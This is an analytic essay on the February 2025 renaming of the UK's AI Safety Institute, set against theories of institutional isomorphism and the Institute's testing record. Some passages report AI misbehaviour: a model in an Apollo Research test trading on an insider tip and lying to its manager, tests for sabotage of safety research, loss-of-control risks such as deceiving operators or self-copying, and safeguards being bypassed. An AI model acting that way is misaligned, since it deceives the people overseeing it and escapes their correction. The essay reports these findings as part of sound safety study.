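# Why the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute: institutional isomorphism and its rivals

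## What changed on 14 February 2025, and what did not

The AI Security Institute is a research body of the British government. It tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and studies how they could cause serious harm. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and on 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Britain had held no general election since the previous July. The prime minister, the technology secretary and the Institute's chair all kept their posts, and the abbreviation was still AISI.

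### From taskforce to Institute

The Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had spent four months building. On 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, ministers made the team permanent under a new name and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the Institute took over the taskforce's safety research and model testing, while the search for new uses of AI in public services and the effort to build up British AI capability stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Institute was also part of DSIT, but from the start its testing staff were separate from the officials whose job was to promote AI.

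Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, argued for such a body to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). She said that companies tested their own models to no common standard, and that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The body's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

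The Institute had no statutory powers. In the founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that it was not a regulator, that it would not certify any system as safe and that it would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The same paper set out four areas for its early tests:

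- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that serve honest users and criminals alike, such as help with chemistry, biology or hacking
- societal impacts, among them biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily a user can get round a model's safeguards
- loss of control, where a model deceives its operators, copies itself or adapts to their attempts to intervene

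The ministers said, "Both AI safety and security are in scope". The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described a remit that ran from social harms like bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

After Labour won the July 2024 general election, Keir Starmer became prime minister and made Kyle technology secretary. According to *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025), Kyle told executives of large technology companies soon afterwards that a coming AI bill would make the Institute an arm's-length body, operating at some distance from ministers. By February 2025 the government had not introduced the bill, and the Institute was still part of DSIT.

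### What Kyle announced in Munich

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of ministers, diplomats and military officers. Three days earlier, an international AI summit in Paris had closed with a declaration that Britain declined to sign. Journalists had the main points before he spoke, and McKeon (2025) published them at one minute past midnight in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

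The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect the Institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. (The Plan for Change is the Starmer government's list of targets for its term.) In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave another reason, that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to be doing.

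The new name came with some new work. The Institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and one of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw possession of AI tools optimised for that purpose. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, on the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interprets this partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. This interpretation goes further than the announcement, in which officials described the laboratory's role only as assessing risks.

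Kyle also said he had instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public. He named no country when he gave the instruction, though he praised American companies for taking security seriously and, elsewhere in the speech, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. The 2023 paper had already covered open models, but the emphasis on a model's country of origin was new.

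Officials wrote that the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", a line that made the headlines. Kyle was blunter in Munich, saying that the Institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it was not for them to decide what counts as bias or discrimination.

In that sentence, the government dropped bias from the Institute's remit and disclaimed a focus on freedom of speech, which had never been in it. Bias had been included since 2023, under societal impacts, and ministers had even suggested that the Institute might build tools to check training data for it. Freedom of speech appears nowhere in the four areas, where the nearest items are disinformation, manipulation and trust in institutions.

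### "Won't change"

In the same press release, Kyle promised that the Institute's work "won't change". Hogarth, who remained chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. McKeon set Kyle's assurance beside the department's sentence about bias. Both can be true only if bias was always a marginal part of the work, despite what the founding paper promised.

Kyle's later wording did not settle whether the Institute's focus had changed. On 24 February, ten days after Munich, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. In that letter, Kyle (2025) used the future tense, announcing as a decision that the Institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement to Parliament the same day (reproduced in the House of Lords version, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he used the present tense, describing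 existing practice. He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" those subjects and that the new name better reflects priorities it has always had.

In both documents Kyle added that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly). This only partly answered Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who had said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms if the Institute was not to handle them. As Kyle described them, the two programmes help others to reduce bias and adopt AI responsibly, whereas in 2023 ministers had proposed that the Institute itself test advanced models for bias.

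The renaming left Starmer, Kyle and Hogarth in their posts and the Institute in DSIT. The Institute gained no power over companies, and Kyle assured his audience that its testing was no barrier to market access. Its mission statement changed at some point after the renaming. The aim on the AI Security Institute's government web page, *About us*, is now to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The sentence stating that aim uses neither "safety" nor "security" except in the Institute's name.

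Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, broke up DSIT, the Institute's parent department, and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He kept "Security" in the Institute's name. Yet that November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for an international compact on "AI safety".

### Two words for overlapping dangers

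Although "safety" and "security" often mean much the same in everyday English, engineers separate them by where the danger comes from. Safety work deals with the ways a system could hurt people or damage its surroundings through breakdown, poor design or ordinary human error, even if nobody intends harm. Security work deals with opponents who have a goal and try another route when the first one fails.

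Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, opens with the Institute's renaming as an example of the difference between safety and security, and argues that Chinese, which has one common word for both, needs two. Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Zhao grants that this is not a complete definition, and the two often overlap. For example, a cyber-attack that disables a train's brakes is a security breach that leads to a safety accident, and an emergency maintenance password meant for safety can let an intruder in.

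The misuse of AI fits the rule of thumb badly. When a criminal gets a chatbot to help with a nerve agent, the harm runs from the system out into the world, which makes it a matter of safety, but it starts with a malicious person, which is what security specialists look for. Kyle was also using "security" in the sense of "national security". In Munich he spoke of risks to the British people, their way of life and the country's sovereignty. He chiefly meant protecting the country from people who use AI models, whereas an engineer who works on AI security may spend the day stopping thieves from copying one.

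Loss of control can count as either safety or security. It needs no outside attacker, so by the engineers' test it belongs to safety. But a model that deceives its operators and works around their controls poses much the same practical problem as an intruder, and a large-scale loss of control would threaten any state. Kyle kept it in the Institute's remit. He told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, although the press release does not mention the subject. The Institute's staff still work on it under the new name. In November 2026 they warned Burnham by letter that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

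Bias is the hard case. A model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group usually has no attacker behind it and endangers no state. It is difficult to call that a security problem in any of these senses, and easy to call it a safety problem in the broad sense that ministers used in 2023. Side by side, the subjects of the founding paper and of the 2025 announcement look like this:

| Subject | Does someone intend the harm? | Founding paper, 2023 | Announcement, February 2025 |
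|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | In | In |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | In | In |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse images | Yes | Cyber-crime, in general terms | In, with a new team |
| Loss of human control | Not necessarily | In | In the speech, absent from the press release |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Often | In | No mention |
| Biased outputs, discrimination | Usually not | In | Ruled out by name |
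| Freedom of speech | Does not apply | Not among the four areas | Ruled out by name |

### What needs explaining

The renaming was several decisions at once, and they are easier to explain apart.

The most visible change was the choice of the word "security". Ministers had put both safety and security in the institute's scope in 2023, so neither the old name nor the new one is complete. If the government had only wanted to be accurate, it could have used both words or neither.

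The new name did not require Kyle to exclude bias and freedom of speech from the Institute's work, but he repeated the exclusion in his speech, letter and written statement. One of the subjects he excluded had never been on the Institute's own list.

Labour had been in office for seven months when the institute was renamed. Shortly before the Paris summit, Kyle was still writing to Onwurah about "AI safety" and the AI Safety Institute. Within weeks he announced the new name to a foreign audience at a security conference, and Parliament received formal notice ten days later.

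The last change was a greater emphasis on economic growth. Officials put growth in the title of a press release about weapons and crime, and the same release announced an agreement with the American AI company Anthropic on economic opportunities. Kyle began his speech with slow growth and high taxes before he discussed any risks. The underlying argument was that people adopt a technology sooner when they trust it. Donelan had made a version of this argument in 2023, but it became more prominent in 2025.

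One cause need not explain all four. A wish for accuracy might explain the word but not the date, and an economic programme might explain the packaging but not the treatment of bias. There are five main explanations. The government's own is that the new name better describes what the Institute had always done. A second is that British ministers, unsure of the right course, imitated the language of the American administration that had taken office in January 2025. A third is that Britain changed the name under pressure, to stay in favour with the United States, on which it depended for its AI companies and much else. Sociologists treat imitation and pressure of this sort as two forms of institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations become alike in search of legitimacy, whether or not it makes them more effective. Some observers point to the Paris summit, which either prompted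 the change or merely offered a convenient date for it. Others attribute the change to the Labour government alone, which had decided by January 2025 that AI was a route to economic growth and wanted an institute whose name would not frighten investors.

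## Institutional isomorphism and how to test it on one case

Two of these five explanations, imitation and pressure, go back to one article in the sociology of organisations, DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which asked why organisations are so similar. The German sociologist Max Weber's classic answer, from early in the twentieth century, was that competition pushes firms and states towards the same efficient, rule-bound bureaucracy, his "iron cage". DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the force behind bureaucracy. They also described a paradox in which managers who each act rationally to change their own organisation end up making all of them more alike.

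The managers gain legitimacy. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of this research, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) explain that an organisation needs society's acceptance to operate, and earns it by meeting expectations about what a proper organisation looks like. A name is a good place to look for this sort of change because it doesn't affect how well tests of AI models run.

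### Which field?

DiMaggio and Powell argued that the process happens within an organisational field, a set of organisations that deal with, watch and compare themselves to one another in a recognised area of activity. A field can include suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals. Its members create it by paying attention to one another, so its borders need not match an industry's. Boxenbaum and Jonsson find, however, that researchers typically treat an industry as a field.

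Whether the Institute's renaming counts as isomorphism depends almost entirely on the field chosen for comparison. Among the national bodies that governments had set up to test AI, "AI safety institute" was the usual name in early 2025, so the renaming made the British one less like its peers. But it made the Institute more like the parts of the British state that deal with threats, such as the Home Office and the defence laboratory that became its partners that February. Anyone who explains the renaming by isomorphism therefore has to specify the field before looking at the result, because otherwise almost any new name would count as a move towards some organisation.

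### Three ways of growing alike

DiMaggio and Powell trace coercive isomorphism to pressure on organizations "by other organizations upon which they are dependent" and to the expectations of the wider society. Orders are only one form of this pressure. A state may give grants only to bodies that keep their accounts in a certain way, and a manufacturer may buy only from certified suppliers. The sociologist Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, takes his examples from relations between states. The United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War, and the International Monetary Fund lends on condition that the borrower reforms.

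Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. When nobody can work out which design will succeed, copying a respected one saves thought and protects the decision-maker from blame if it fails, because others would have done the same. Beckert's example is "zero tolerance" policing, which other American cities copied from New York although researchers could not establish that it had reduced crime. He distinguishes mimetic copiers, who are disoriented, from those who copy out of attraction because they have concluded that the model is better.

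Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People with the same training bring the same ideas of proper conduct to whichever organisation employs them. After 1945 the American occupation authorities wanted competition law in Germany, where cartels had long organised industry. They found a small, marginal group of Freiburg School economists who already opposed cartels, sponsored their training and visits to the United States, and helped them into the posts from which they drafted the 1957 law. The professional community that formed around the law later took its ideas into European law. Beckert uses this case to illustrate the influence of professional networks, but an occupying power and a foreign model also played a part, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed.

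DiMaggio and Powell turned their account into a dozen hypotheses. Four of them bear on the renaming:

- The more an organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble that other organisation.
- The more its resources come from a single source, the more it will come to resemble whoever supplies them.
- The less certain it is which means will achieve its ends, the more it will model itself on organisations that it thinks successful.
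- The more ambiguous its goals, the more it will do the same.

The hypotheses about dependence fit the Institute closely, because it belonged to one department, had no statute of its own, and could be renamed by its minister in a speech. But they explain only why the Institute accepted the new name, which was never in doubt. The behaviour to be explained is the British government's, so the dependence that matters is the government's dependence on someone outside it.

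The hypotheses about uncertainty also fit. In 2023 nobody knew which tests of a model would predict harm in the world, and the Institute's goal, to "minimise surprise", was very open-ended. But both conditions had held since the Institute opened, so they can help explain why ministers were open to borrowing an idea, but not why they borrowed one in February 2025.

All four hypotheses have the form "the more X, the more Y". Researchers test such claims by comparing many organisations, so one renaming can neither confirm nor refute them. A single case can still show whether a mechanism left the expected traces, such as a demand, an earlier model or a staff protest, and whether these came in the right order.

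### Changing the name and keeping the work

Six years before DiMaggio and Powell, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan noticed that the form society expects of an organisation may be inefficient, and that different parts of society may expect incompatible things. They proposed that organisations often respond by decoupling, which means changing their outward form to gain legitimacy while their staff carry on working as before, in the way they think effective.

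Boxenbaum and Jonsson review cases of decoupling, in which an organisation's practice departs from its formal policy. Managers at Swedish Rail pushed through a radical reform that they expected to cause near chaos, and were surprised that it barely affected train operations. An American liberal arts college had affirmative action policies, but the officer in charge kept considerable freedom in hiring. American companies that adopted long-term pay plans for their chief executives late, under pressure rather than from need, were less likely to carry the plans out than early adopters. Other studies found decoupling more common where an organisation was under strong coercion or distrusted whoever was applying it.

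A decoupled form works only as long as outsiders take it on trust, which Meyer and Rowan called "the logic of confidence and good faith". They concluded that a decoupled organisation will try to avoid inspection, or at least control it.

The renaming could be decoupling of this kind, if ministers wanted credit from some audience for the word "security" and were content for the testers to go on as before. Two facts fit this reading badly, though neither rules it out. First, Kyle promised in public that the work would not change, and a minister who hopes to impress an outsider with a new name does not usually add that it makes no difference. He might do so if he also needed to reassure researchers and companies. Second, Kyle planned to share the Institute's test results with allies, who could then see what it tests. Keeping the results from the public looks like avoiding scrutiny, but any government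 would withhold tests on biological weapons. The Americans were the likeliest audience for a gesture, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that companies are reluctant to decouple when they are close to a government that may be monitoring them. The same caution ought to apply between governments.

### How well the theory has held up

Researchers have used DiMaggio and Powell's three mechanisms more than they have tested them. In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed 26 empirical articles that had tried to measure the mechanisms, and found that a measure of one could often have served for another. If a company adopts a practice soon after its largest customers do, for example, one researcher may record imitation and another pressure from the customers, and the data will fit both. The institute's renaming poses the same problem. If British ministers began to talk like American ones, the resemblance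 alone would be consistent with either copying or pressure.

Mizruchi and Fein also thought researchers favoured imitation because explanations based on power had gone out of fashion among North American social scientists, and that this had little to do with evidence. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that imitation is easier to study with the quantitative methods many of these researchers prefer. Both are reasons not to settle on "Britain copied America" just because imitation is the most familiar form of the theory.

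Public agencies seem susceptible to isomorphism. In an American survey, Peter Frumkin and Joseph Galaskiewicz (2004) found government organisations more open to all three kinds of influence than businesses and non-profit bodies. An agency that cannot point to sales or profits has more need to look legitimate. The finding makes it reasonable to suspect isomorphism at the Institute before looking at the documents, but it describes a population and does not show which agencies, or which of their decisions, it applies to.

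Researchers also have to decide what "more alike" means. Rachel Ashworth, George Boyne and Rick Delbridge (2009) distinguished compliance, which is movement towards what an outside pressure demands, from convergence, which is the members of a field becoming more like one another. Earlier studies had not separated the two, but organisations can comply without converging. Suppose that ministers want every council to score 10 on some scale of modern management, and one council goes from 2 to 5 while another goes from 6 to 9. Both have complied, but the gap between them is still 4. Ashworth and her colleagues followed 101 English public organisations from 2001 to 2004 and found that compliance was common but convergence was weaker. A study that measured only compliance would therefore have given the theory more support than one that measured only convergence.

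So in renaming its institute, Britain could have moved towards what Washington wanted without the institute becoming more like the American one, or the world's institutes becoming more like one another. Evidence that other countries kept the word "safety" would count against convergence in the field, but it would not show that Britain had been free of pressure.

How similar organisations become also depends on which part of them one examines. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 1987 study of American schools in which the upper levels of administration had grown more alike than the levels closer to the classroom. On that pattern, the Institute's name and its ministers' speeches should follow outside fashion sooner than its tests do. In American higher education, by contrast, colleges' programmes became more varied as the field matured, because the colleges were also competing for students. A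 meta-analysis by Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander (2009) did find that all three pressures make organisations more similar. Boxenbaum and Jonsson nevertheless judge that, after three decades, it is difficult to say how well the evidence supports the theory, because it is unclear what should become similar and at what level. They want the theory stated in a form that evidence could refute.

Beckert's objection goes deeper, because he denies that the mechanisms inherently make institutions more alike. Power can keep institutions different when the powerful side has no interest in sameness, as when colonial governments denied their subjects the political rights that existed at home. Imitation fails when people regard the model as foreign, and German lawmakers in the early twentieth century fought an estate tax partly because it was British. Experts who face the same problem do not always reach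 the same answer either. France, Britain and the United States had much the same task in building railways, but each organised it differently, according to its own habits of regulation. Beckert also adds competition, which DiMaggio and Powell had deliberately left out. Countries that compete for investment may copy one another's rules, or each may look for a niche. On this argument, competition for AI companies could have produced a British institute for AI security unlike anything in the competing countries.

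Beckert keeps the theory but wants researchers to name the conditions under which each mechanism leads to similarity. He lists several, including a strong outside power, a model that local people accept as legitimate, and professional ideas that cross borders, though he admits that the list is still rather vague. If the same cause can produce both similarity and difference, an explanation of the renaming has to show the steps by which the cause operated, not only the direction in which the Institute moved.

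### What each mechanism predicts for the renaming

If pressure explains the renaming, Britain must have depended on another government for something it valued, and that government must have made a demand, or ministers must have had grounds to expect one. The renaming should have come after that demand or expectation and moved in the direction the other government wanted. Britain meets the first condition because it depends on the United States for AI companies, among other things.

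It is hard to test the claim that a minister acted because he anticipated an ally's demand. If he guessed what the ally wanted and acted first, the archive will contain no letter of complaint, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against the claim. There should still be traces on his own side, such as a briefing that discusses the likely American reaction or an early word to the embassy. If someone asserts anticipation without pointing to any such trace, no evidence could refute their explanation.

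If imitation explains the renaming on 14 February 2025, ministers must already have known of a model to copy. The Institute's American counterpart cannot have supplied the name, because it kept "Safety" in its own until June. Ministers could at most have copied an American way of talking about AI. The order of the two renamings hardly weakens the case for American pressure, since a government can ask an ally to do something it has not yet done itself.

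Imitation to gain legitimacy should also be fairly open, since a respected model can't help if nobody recognises it. Beckert describes politicians in Eastern Europe in the early 1990s who presented their new institutions as copies of admired foreign ones, to allay suspicion that the designs favoured their own side. Kyle mentioned no foreign model in either of the reasons he gave for the name. This is mild evidence against copying of the Eastern European kind. It is weaker evidence against quiet copying, and a Labour minister may have had reasons not to advertise any influence from a Republican administration.

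Professional norms should have worked against the change. Many researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI call their subject "AI safety", and they share conferences, journals and a vocabulary. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that professional groups speed up the spread of practices that suit their norms and slow those that conflict with them. In one study, mutual fund firms with a strong body of financial analysts were much slower than others to offer index funds, which make an analyst's skill look unnecessary. In other cases, employees have refused to go along with decoupling when it took them too far from their professional role. If the Institute's staff were attached to "safety", we would expect delay, objections, resignations or continued use of the old word.

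Their silence, if they were silent, could have several explanations. The minister could decide without them, so they may have objected and lost. They may have thought the word unimportant as long as the tests continued. Some of them may also have belonged to another profession. Specialists in cyber-attacks and weapons have their own training and networks, and for them "security" is the natural word. The more of these specialists the Institute recruited, the more its professional norms would have favoured the new name.

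If isomorphism was at work across the field, the renaming should also have influenced other governments. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research which found that others begin to adopt a contested practice once a former staunch opponent does, because the conversion suggests that the dispute is over. The British government had hosted the first AI Safety Summit and was as closely identified with the phrase "AI safety" as any government. If others took its change of wording as a signal, they should have made similar changes.

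### Weighing one piece of evidence

A fact favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely to occur if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of these two likelihoods measures how strongly the fact favours the first. This follows from Bayes' rule, which can make an argument more rigorous even where nobody knows the exact numbers. The usual mistake in a case like this is to collect facts that fit a favoured explanation without asking whether they fit its rivals equally well.

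Kyle's promise that the Institute's work "won't change" can be considered under three accounts of the renaming. In the first, the government corrected the name to match work that was already about security. In the second, it decoupled the name from the work, adopting the word "security" for an audience while leaving a mixed programme as it was. In the third, it redirected the Institute, changing the name and the work together. The probabilities here are illustrative, not estimates, and each account starts with the same chance.

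| Account | Chance before the promise | Chance of such a promise if the account is true | Chance after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name corrected | 33% | 90% | 43% |
| Name decoupled from the work | 33% | 80% | 38% |
| Institute redirected | 33% | 40% | 19% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting chance multiplied by the likelihood beside it, then divided by the sum of the three products. The promise is some evidence against redirection, because a minister who was changing the programme would have been less likely to deny it. That likelihood is not lower because ministers do give such reassurances even when a programme is changing. The promise does almost nothing to distinguish correction from decoupling, because the work stays the same under both accounts and a minister would probably say so. The odds between them move from even to 9 to 8, or 53 per cent against 47.

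Perhaps the figure for decoupling should be 50 per cent, because an open promise of no change spoils a gesture meant for outsiders. The odds would then be 9 to 5 in favour of correction, or 64 per cent. A minister's sentence about his own motives can support little more than that modest lean.

Evidence about the programme before 2025 would separate the two accounts far better. A complete list of the Institute's projects up to the renaming might show that nearly all of them were on weapons, cyber-attacks and similar threats. The chance of such a list would be, say, 80 per cent if the new name merely corrected the old one, and 20 per cent if ministers had either put the word "security" on a mixed programme or turned a mixed programme towards security. Taken into account after the promise, the list would raise the probability of correction from 43 to 75 per cent and cut that of decoupling from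 38 to 17. A list full of work on bias and persuasion would have the opposite effect.

The same arithmetic gives a misleading result if one source is counted several times. Kyle's promise, Hogarth's similar assurance and the written statement to Parliament all came within ten days from the people responsible for the decision, and they agreed because those people were defending the same announcement. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with odds of 9 to 8, would raise the probability of correction over decoupling from 53 to 59 per cent with no new information.

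## The government's account: a more accurate name for the same work

The government says the Institute's staff had been working on threats to national security all along, and that Kyle changed the name to match. In a broadcast interview on the day of the announcement, posted by Brooksl on Dailymotion, he said he was changing the name because he wanted "to be honest with the public" about the work. In his six or seven months as technology secretary, he had seen the staff examine new models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. AI companies were cooperating voluntarily so that they could deal with those dangers before releasing the models, and Kyle thought the public would find this reassuring.

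If he was right, a new minister noticed that the name was misleading and replaced it, and we don't need a theory of imitation or pressure to explain the change. This is the easiest of the five explanations to check, because the Institute published a good deal about its work before and after February 2025.

### The case for "security"

Hogarth had led the body since it was a taskforce, so he was in a position to know whether it had focused on security from the start, as he claimed in the press release. His report from a year before the renaming, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), partly supports this claim. It listed misuse first among four areas of testing, and the only kinds of misuse it named were chemical and biological work and cyber-attacks. The other areas were societal impacts, AI systems that act on their own, and the safeguards that companies build into their models.

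These priorities date from before Kyle took office. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written during the institute's first year, explains that staff chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government had special expertise, such as national security, and work that would not duplicate anyone else's. That is a good argument for leaning towards security. A university can test a chatbot for bias as well as a ministry can, but it can't easily test whether the chatbot gives sound advice on nerve agents, because the people who could judge the answers work with classified information.

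In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) also wrote that the AI capabilities that matter most to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months. The AI Safety Institute (2024) had measured a similar rise over an earlier period. It put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023.

The word "safety" could also mislead. Britain had passed an Online Safety Act in 2023 to deal with harmful content on the internet, and someone who knew of the act might well have thought that an AI Safety Institute policed what chatbots could say. Kyle did not make this argument, but it would help to explain why he said the Institute would not concern itself with freedom of speech, which it had never done.

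### What ministers had meant by the two words

Kyle's use of "security" does not match the government's own earlier definition, which is a problem for its account of the name change. The 2023 founding paper gave working definitions of AI safety and AI security. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating the deliberate or accidental harms of AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them.

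By these definitions, testing whether a chatbot can help a terrorist is safety work, and so is nearly everything Kyle described in his interview. Security was only part of one of the four areas in the founding paper, covering break-ins and the theft of the files that make up a model. The old name therefore fitted the department's own published vocabulary better than the new one.

Kyle's letter and written statement do not mention the definitions at the back of the policy paper, and he did not explain why they no longer held. Definitions can change, and he was plainly talking about national security. He could also fairly say that hardly anyone reads such definitions. But he appealed instead to public expectations, without citing a survey or any other evidence of what the public expected. Even if he was right about those expectations, a name can match them and still describe the work badly.

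### Bias in the early work

The written statement of 24 February, published by UK Parliament, makes the strongest version of the claim, that the new name reflects priorities the staff "have always focussed on". The word "always" is wrong about bias. When the AI Safety Institute explained its approach to testing in February 2024, it presented three case studies from its early work, on misuse, AI systems that act on their own, and bias.

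The bias work had two parts. In the first, the researchers repeated a published study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, using the same prompts on a wider range of newer models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. For example, some models still responded to the prompt "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces.

For the other part, the researchers designed a test of their own. They wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a language model, in the role of a friend, to recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93 per cent of the time and historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less well off, the figures were 13 per cent and 74 per cent. The researchers chose careers because biased advice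 could cost someone money. In designing this test, the Institute decided what counts as bias, although Kyle told his Munich audience that its scientists were not doing so.

The government has a reasonable reply. The Institute's staff and outside partners had prepared these studies as demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, and the Institute said they were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations. It also said it wanted to build on the bias work, but would focus particularly on psychological and epistemic impacts, meaning how AI affects people's minds and beliefs.

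Bias then became less prominent in the Institute's publications. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, gave the first technical results from its tests of public models. These covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not effects on society. The staff's later account of the Institute's priorities described the societal work as studying whether AI can manipulate beliefs and whether its advice is safe, and did not mention bias. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had named as a research director in 2023, was well known for her work on algorithmic bias at Twitter. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that Chowdhury and the Institute would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects.

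So Kyle ruled out a subject that the Institute had apparently dropped about a year earlier. He could accurately have said that the staff had tried working on bias, moved on, and did not intend to return to it. Hogarth's "from the start" is too strong for the same reason. His own February 2024 report called the Institute's first major project the "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier AI, and the founding paper had listed measuring bias as an example of sociotechnical work.

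Kyle also overstated how new his candour was when he told the interviewer that he was being honest about the work "for the first time". The Institute had been publishing on weapons and hacking for a year. It had reported that simple prompting broke the safeguards of language models immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. It had worked with the security company Trail of Bits to estimate how far a model could help a novice through each step of a cyber-attack, and had found a limited number of tasks where it might. In *Our First Year*, a post of November 2024, the Institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, said that they had tested 16 models and listed cyber-attacks and chemical and biological misuse first among their concerns. The only item in Kyle's list that the Institute's published priorities had not included was "radiological".

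### The work since February 2025

If the new name was accurate, the Institute's later work should be mostly about security, and much of it is. In 2026 its staff found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of their multi-step simulated cyber-attacks from beginning to end. The Institute also reported that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, so this was the sort of testing Kyle had asked for when he told the Institute to examine models wherever they came from.

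The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 also concentrated on dangerous capabilities and defences. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), the staff found that safeguards had improved, but they could still get round them in every system they tested.

Other work fits the name less well. A week after the renaming, the AI Security Institute described its tests as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy and safeguards, and mentioned "societal resilience" only as a further line of research. It still kept studying how AI affects ordinary people. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which *Science* published. In April 2026 it released a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, which found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how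 sycophantic the model is. A hostile state might be interested in mass persuasion, but sycophancy occurs without an attacker, so it is harder to describe as a security problem.

Research on loss of control expanded too. The Institute has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in 2025 it set up the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. An experiment from the Institute's early days shows why this subject fits awkwardly under "security". Apollo Research, one of its partners, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's shares, told it that insider trading was illegal, then had a simulated colleague pass it a tip. The model traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time and often lied to its manager about it. It was under pressure to make money, but nobody had told it to break the law.

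Even the grants the Institute offered under its new name included ordinary safety work. It invited researchers to apply for up to £200,000 each from a £5 million fund, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure as examples of what the fund would support.

| Strand of work | Before the renaming | Since | Change |
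|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tested from 2023 | Longer simulated attacks, open and closed models compared | Grew |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Tested from 2023 | Still on the list of tests | Continued |
| Criminal misuse | One interest of the societal impacts team | Its own team, with the Home Office | Grew |
| Safeguards | Tested from 2023 | Tested across leading systems | Continued |
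| Loss of control | Demonstrations, then tests of autonomy | Sabotage tests, funding for alignment | Grew |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Main focus of societal work from 2024 | Large experiments, study of sycophancy | Continued |
| Bias and discrimination | Two studies, published February 2024 | Excluded by the minister | Ended, apparently in 2024 |

In 2024, the Institute's staff wrote that their societal impacts team now considered criminal misuse and social destabilisation, so Kyle's new criminal misuse team took over and expanded existing work. This supports his promise that the work would not change, but it also shows that the societal strand had been moving towards crime before the renaming.

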